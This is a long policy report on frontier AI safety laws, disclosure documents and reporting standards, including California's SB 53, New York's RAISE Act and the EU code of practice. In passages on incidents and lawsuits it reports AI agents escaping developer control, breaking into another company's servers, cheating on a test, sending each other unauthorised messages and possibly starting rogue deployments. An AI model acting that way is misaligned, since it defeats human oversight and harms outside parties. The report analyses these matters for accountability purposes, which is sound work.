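A large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

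The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also describe publicly how it approaches "industry-consensus best practices". This gives the Frontier Model Forum's guidance a small legal role, although companies can still ignore it.

The statute sets no minimum standard for these practices. A company could comply whether it acts when a model can help a novice or waits until the model can replace a world expert, as long as it publishes its threshold and keeps to it.

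#### Reports on new models

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can include all of this in a system card, so the law mostly requires a document that the leading companies were already publishing.

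A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with California's SB 53 by disclosing that. An earlier bill, SB 1047, had a section on third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), SB 53 left that section out, but Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, predicted that audit rules could return.

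Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use needs no transparency report. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law would not have required a public transparency report on the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

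#### Reports on incidents

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe. It also covers tampering with a model's weights, theft of them, or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. The only other event that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

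The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company in this sense. The agents cheated on a test and sent each other unauthorised messages, but lawyers could argue at length about whether that was deception aimed at OpenAI. The reporting law may not cover the best-known incident of its first year, so it needs a better definition. The definition of a control incident that US agencies published in October would fit much better, because it doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt.

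#### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

GovBuddy's text of the act also includes whistleblower protections, which matter because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed its framework. A developer can't punish covered employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

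### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

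The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The act now has the same $500 million revenue test as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

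Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight as the main remaining differences between the New York and California laws. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), while California allows 15 days for most incidents. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, so a 72-hour deadline would be a big change for any incident the act covers.

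New York will also have a new office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This could be the most useful difference, because frontier AI changes faster than legislatures can pass laws, and the office could make a vague requirement more specific without waiting for a new statute.

Both state laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one by passing a law. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI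 and also tell the states to do nothing. He thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act gives little detail on how to do this, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides it.

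The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to write the Code. They wrote three drafts, with comments from roughly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

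*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the act whether or not they sign. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the three chapters another way. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as the companies that signed, but must do more work to prove that it has met them.

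#### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework. It also sends a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the European market. The report covers the risk assessment, the safeguards, any outside evaluation and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

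The public may get much less. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company could decide that it needs to publish hardly anything. Signatories can also remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

California does roughly the opposite. Anyone can read a large developer's framework, apart from redactions, but the state doesn't receive a full report on each model. A developer that sells in both places has to satisfy both, so the public gains from the Californian law and the regulator gains from the European one. The rules compare as follows:

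| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Main reader of the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

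For a company with $50 billion in sales, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

#### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market.

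In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Reporting deadlines do little for incidents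 that companies haven't noticed.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's only official action by then had been to send requests for information.

Any case may depend on whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in October by Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The act has exemptions for research, and a company could argue that they cover an unreleased model in a test environment. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this argument by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading seems reasonable, since an agent that breaks into another company's servers has effects outside the laboratory.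 But no court has ruled on it, and if the companies won, European law would have a gap at the stage where the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

Even with a favourable ruling, officials wouldn't know whether a company's reports are accurate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about test results and computing power.

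### Why formal standards lag behind

Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies exactly how to run a biological test or what score is too high. A formal standard could, but existing standards cover other things.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the best-known standard for AI. It sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities and checks that an organisation uses to manage its AI. A bank with a customer-service chatbot can follow it as easily as a frontier developer. Auditors can certify that a company assesses risks, keeps records, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes.

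Certification is worth having, but it wouldn't have settled how the invented companies Alder and Birch should treat their unclear biological results. Both followed their own procedures, so both could have been certified despite reaching opposite decisions.

The European standards under the AI Act are more specific, but most of the work concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to cover subjects including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply with the parts of the act they cover. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in large part because the standards weren't ready. Most of those rules now apply from 2 December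 2027, according to Help Net Security, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

An international standard usually takes about three years because national bodies have to comment on drafts and vote on them. This is a good way to make rules that many countries will accept. But in December 2023, only a few developers had a safety framework, and Anthropic has changed the wording of its thresholds at least three times in 2026 alone. If a committee had started turning Anthropic's 2023 policy into a standard the day it was released, the standard would have been obsolete by the time it was published.

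Speed is one problem for standards. Another is that a standard needs a method that gives the same answer when different people repeat it. No such method exists yet for many frontier risks, and the companies hold most of the data that a committee would need to develop one. Practices that resemble ordinary management, such as keeping logs and naming who can stop a test, are ready for a standard now, but capability thresholds probably aren't.

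California may soon give existing standards more influence. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register and submit a procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those from ISO and NIST. The laws don't require companies to commission an audit, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help reduce legal liability. Auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work, an arrangement that the White House accord allows. But if the standards don't cover frontier tests, a company could gain some legal protection from an audit that didn't cover the most dangerous part of its work.

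### Safety promises as advertising

Under consumer law, an agency can take a company to court for telling customers something important that isn't true. The rule covers claims about any product, including AI agents, so it applies without a definition of a frontier model.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has long applied this rule to privacy policies. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order about its privacy promises. Lawyers could make much the same argument about safety frameworks, which companies also write voluntarily.

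The promise has to be specific enough to be false. A court would be unlikely to fine Alder for writing "we take safety seriously" on its website. But if Alder wrote that "staff monitor every agent test around the clock" and the monitors left at six each evening, the claim would be false, and a business choosing an AI supplier might well have relied on it.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC may be considering several legal theories, but documents on both safeguards and incidents would let its lawyers compare what the companies promised with what happened.

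California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

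Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. It treats unsafe testing a little like a chemical leak from a factory, which neighbours can object to whatever the factory promised.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). These steps may help OpenAI argue about what a court should order now, but they do little to answer the claim that earlier statements were misleading. No court has ruled on the allegations.

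California wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, a defendant would owe $200,000, but if it counted one for each misled customer, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion.

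Private groups are suing under the same law. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court-ordered changes, not fines. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so consumer law gives outsiders a chance to act when the state doesn't.

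### Will companies write weaker frameworks?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less. Alder might replace "we test every model for biological risk every three months" with "we test models at appropriate intervals", which it could hardly violate. Consumer law adds to this incentive because vague claims are much harder to prove false.

Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably reply that the act makes such a change visible. A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Alder would have to explain publicly why it had stopped naming an interval. It couldn't avoid explaining by withdrawing the framework, and it couldn't legally keep telling customers that it tested every three months if it had stopped.

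The reply works less well for a company's first framework, which can be vague from the start and has no earlier version to compare with. The act also doesn't require the justification to be good, so "we need more flexibility" might be enough. And 30 days is long enough that Alder could perhaps relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed version and publish its explanation three weeks later.

Fines are also unlikely to be the main reason for vague frameworks. Some companies weakened theirs before SB 53 took effect. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue, which is little reason to rewrite a safety policy or to follow one. Lawsuits over misleading claims could cost far more. If Bonta wins a large penalty, company lawyers will probably soon review all the safety claims on their websites.

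The most reliable fix is for regulators to require the specific details that companies would rather leave out, such as how often they test and who can stop a release. Alder would then break the rules if it published only that it tests at "appropriate intervals". New York's new office could start by requiring these details, if its rulemaking power allows it.

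## In what documents do these practices reach the public?

California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but many other documents on frontier safety are voluntary. Developers, their industry forum, governments and independent evaluators all write them, on different schedules and for different readers:

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What it reliably contains | What it usually leaves out |
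|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Before the models it covers, with revisions later | Risks, thresholds, promised safeguards, who decides | Which test result counts as reaching a threshold |
| System card | The developer | At or near a model's release | Test scores, the developer's verdict on each threshold | Sample questions, full test conditions |
| Risk report | The developer | Every three to six months at Anthropic | An argument about overall risk | Some of the evidence for the argument |
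| Forum brief or technical report | The Frontier Model Forum, with its members | Irregularly | Shared terms and recommended methods | Which members follow them |
| Government guidance | Safety institutes and other agencies | Often around a summit or after incidents | Recommended practices | Whether any company follows them |
| Outside assessment | Evaluators such as METR | Before a release or months after it | An independent judgement | Evidence the developer has redacted |
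| Open tools | Mainly the UK AI Security Institute | At any time, with updates | Working code and instructions | Developers' private tests |

Developers put the threshold for danger in one document and a model's result in another, so readers need at least two of these documents to tell whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Safety frameworks

A framework describes what a company intends to do, so it contains few results. The version number matters because companies revise their frameworks. When METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, it used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. By May 2026, Anthropic was on version 3.3.

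Anthropic keeps a page that lists earlier versions of its safety policy and the date each took effect. For most of the smaller revisions, the page also provides a redline, a copy that marks every change. It lists no redline for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves or rely on Anthropic's explanation.

Since that rewrite, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its safety work. In April it announced that it had met two of them. One was to write a "comprehensive internal report" on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can't read the report, so they can't check that it exists or is comprehensive.

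Readers can quickly judge a framework by picking one threshold and looking for the test that would show a model had reached it. If the framework has no such test, the company will have to explain in the system card how it decided whether the model had reached that threshold.

### System cards

The best place to start in a system card is the company's verdict on each threshold. In the introduction to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. None reached High for AI self-improvement. Treating a model as High can be a precaution, as it was with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

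Readers can also check how the company ran the tests. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the model's lowest reasoning settings because most people use it that way. It tests capabilities at maximum effort to find the most the model can do. Both choices are reasonable, but a refusal rate measured at the lowest settings may not hold for someone using the model at full effort.

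Cards often mention outside testers, but the developer usually decides how much of their work to include. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as having tested that model before release. A list of names doesn't show how long each organisation had or what it was allowed to see.

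### Risk reports and threat reports

A system card covers one model or model family, while a periodic risk report covers everything a company is running. Anthropic's reports are written as arguments, so it is useful to check whether the evidence supports each step.

METR has publicly reviewed several of these risk reports. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted copy. METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

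Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR published objections to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Six months later, METR estimated that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

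Some developers also report on people who misuse their models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes Anthropic's September threat report, which covers a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Real cases like this are easier to learn from than most test scores, although the report can cover only misuse that Anthropic noticed. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to decide who a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform before writing it. Both have a stake in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

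### Guidance from the Forum and governments

The Frontier Model Forum keeps its dated publications on one page, which makes them the easiest part of the record to find. It publishes them irregularly and, for example, released no issue briefs or technical reports between 4 August 2025 and 27 January 2026.

The same page lists the Forum's comments on government drafts, including NIST's outline of a standard for testing AI. Few people will read the comments, but they are useful for learning what the companies wanted officials to change.

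Officials write government guidance to influence companies, so it is poor evidence of what companies do. For example, the October 2026 US guidance on incidents recommends tamper-resistant records of what agents do, but that doesn't show that any developer keeps them. Such guidance is more useful for deciding what to ask a company.

### Open tools

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also publishes software. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free toolkit for setting up and scoring tests of AI models and keeping detailed logs. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect.

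Software alone isn't enough to test a frontier model, because researchers also need a safe place to run untrusted code, access to the models and a lot of computing power. AISI has since published its Engineering Playbook, which explains how it handles these. The Playbook has five parts:

- **Evaluate:** writing tests that other people can repeat and that work on models from different companies
- **Isolate:** containing the model, with stronger barriers for riskier tests
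- **Connect:** managing access to the companies' models, with records of use and control over costs
- **Run:** giving researchers the machines and data they need
- **Scale:** running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers

This is probably the most practical document in the record, since researchers can run the code instead of trusting a description of it. A university group could adopt one part without the rest. The document doesn't include the private questions developers use for their most sensitive tests, or provide access to their unreleased models.

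### Reports by outsiders

Knowing who could edit an outside assessment helps readers judge it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published reports on its pre-release tests separately from the developers. It also helped write the AEF-1 Standard, which members of the AI Evaluator Forum use to try to keep their assessments independent and transparent.

Outsiders can sometimes answer questions that no single company's card could. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge.

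### Following one claim about Claude Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it claimed that using the model internally didn't double the company's pace of AI progress. Doubling is the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's safety policy. The claim is an example of a sentence that a reader may need several documents to check.

#### The threshold

In February, Anthropic defined the threshold as fitting two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the first.

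The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. If they were right and the threshold were based on productivity, Anthropic would have passed it long ago.

#### The result

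Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.88 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). Of 100 repeated versions of the calculation, 32 gave an answer of 2 or more. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model hadn't doubled its progress.

Mowshowitz objects that nobody can rule out a doubling based on those numbers. He is right about the uncertainty, but the threshold concerns only the acceleration caused by AI, and some of the acceleration may have other causes. Readers need an outside report to estimate how much of it AI causes.

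#### The outside report

METR had published one on 5 November, a few days before the card came out. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

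The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because both use Anthropic's own index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. An earlier card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the figure as 1.7. METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That is roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This only just fits Anthropic's conclusion. However, METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, not with 2018 to 2024, and it warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

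METR also tested the model itself, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. But METR tested an early version, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

#### The document for investors

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. It disclosed there that it *had* met the threshold. The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects a certain acceleration, and the company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

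The two statements are compatible, since one is about the effect of Mythos 5.2 and the other about what comes next. But someone who read only the system card could easily have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold. Oddly, investors got the clearer answer. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already read its report alongside the policy and thought the threshold looked crossed.

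#### Where the trail stops

Readers can confirm the definition, the estimates, their uncertainty and the later change in Anthropic's position, but what caused the acceleration is much harder to confirm. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR accepts that its report doesn't make that evidence transparent. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check.

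Earlier public documents were even less informative. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have learned this from the public version alone.

Even so, this is one of the better-documented claims in frontier AI, because Anthropic wrote down a threshold, published an estimate close to it and let outsiders examine private data. For many other claims, the public has no documentation beyond the system card.

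### Making the reports comparable

Two companies can run almost the same test and report it so differently that nobody can compare the results. Several groups have tried to fix this.

#### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for a model. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

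| Group | An example of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which result would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions and how graders marked them |
| Getting the best from the model | Which safeguards were on during the test |
| Performance | The score and its uncertainty |
| Comparison | How human experts did |
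| Interpretation | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organisation and print that organisation's statement in the card.

In the invented example of Alder and Birch, both models scored 78% on a biology benchmark. Under STREAM, the companies would also have to report how experts did on the same questions. The score would be fairly reassuring if experts averaged 95%, but alarming if they averaged 40%.

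In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly for their unusual detail. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one card, but no single card met that many on any one test. On its best-reported test, the o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Claude's met 11 of 23 and Gemini's met 5 of 19.

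The missing details could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that OpenAI's scores didn't show.

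Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The experts answered a harder version of one test, which slightly favors Gemini in that comparison. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but published no example, so readers can't tell whether the model was recalling facts or planning.

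None of the three companies gave an example question for any test, full details of how testers got the model to perform at its best, or a specific result that would have proved their conclusions wrong. The last omission is the most worrying, because a test is of little use if no result could have changed the company's mind.

STREAM covers how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a useless benchmark. Its first version also leaves out red-teaming and experiments with human novices. So far its clearest use has been by researchers grading developers' model cards, although it also has a three-page template for developers.

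#### The OECD framework and other plans

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a broader scheme. In February 2025 it launched a questionnaire through which organisations that develop advanced AI can describe how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD publishes the answers, which cover seven subjects, including how organisations identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated material.

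Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part in this framework, along with Japanese companies such as NEC and Fujitsu. The common questions make it easy to see how two companies approach the same subject. But companies answer in their own words and describe the whole organisation, so the answers are of little help in comparing two models' biology scores, and the framework is more useful to legislators than to biologists.

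The Appia Foundation is planning open specifications for assessments. These could complement STREAM if they define how to run a test, because clear reporting doesn't make two companies' scores comparable when they ran different tests.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have measured openness more broadly by scoring major developers on 100 indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its use and effects after release. Because the index measures disclosure, a high score does not mean that a company's model is safe.

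*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. The researchers invited 23 companies to submit reports. Seven did, and the researchers wrote the reports on the other six of the 13. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle for transparency, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice tended to score slightly higher. Companies that publish their models' weights didn't always score well, and DeepSeek, for example, scored poorly.

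The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, partly because the index changed. That year the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Without xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 46, so the new companies explain only some of the fall. The averages don't show how much of the rest came from stricter indicators and how much from companies disclosing less.

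The index also shows why it is risky to judge a company by one kind of document. A safety framework, for example, is a poor substitute for a report on the model people are using. xAI has published a framework with numerical thresholds, but Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that the company shared no information about its models' risks or how it reduced them.

### Can people use the record?

#### Length

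The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. Anthropic published at least seven system cards between February and November 2026, and a legislator's assistant may have to follow four or five companies.

Researchers need the detail in long documents, and Reed and colleagues want more of it. Length becomes a problem because one document has to serve people with very different needs. OpenAI sensibly publishes a short summary as well. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra uses ordinary language to explain the company's Critical threshold for hacking: with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

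That is about the right level for most readers, but it is the company's own account of its product. Ordinary people will mostly depend on journalists. KSL's article on the METR report takes five or six minutes to read and includes METR's criticism of Anthropic, which a company might leave out of its own summary.

#### Scattered and changing documents

Following the claim about Mythos 5.2 required reading Anthropic's policy page, a system card, a METR report and a financial filing. OpenAI put its August update on GPT-5.6 at a different web address from the original card. The update included OpenAI's first tests of how its models behave with teenagers, so a researcher who downloaded the card in July and never looked again would have missed them.

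Companies also edit cards after publication, and the better cards list the changes. A day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from another model, according to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In September, OpenAI (2026) recorded that it had updated some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests and added the new results in an appendix.

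Anthropic made a more important edit on 11 June, two days after releasing Fable 5, when it rewrote its description of the safeguards that limit the model's use in developing other AI models. The new version described a safeguard that switches to an Opus model, and Anthropic removed a footnote about the earlier design. A journalist's quotation from the first version would have been out of date within two days.

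A change log only helps if it is specific. In the same log, Anthropic says it "corrected a minor error" in its description of one set of results, but a reader would need an old copy to find out what the error was. Without a log, even a major change could go unnoticed. The simplest improvement would be for each company to keep one page per model, with every version of the card, later updates and links to outside reports. This would take little work and wouldn't require companies to reveal anything new.

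#### Who collects the documents

Until companies do this, readers have to rely on trackers, most of which cover one part of the record:

- METR's comparison of safety frameworks is the best starting point for a legislator, but the latest edition dates from December 2025.
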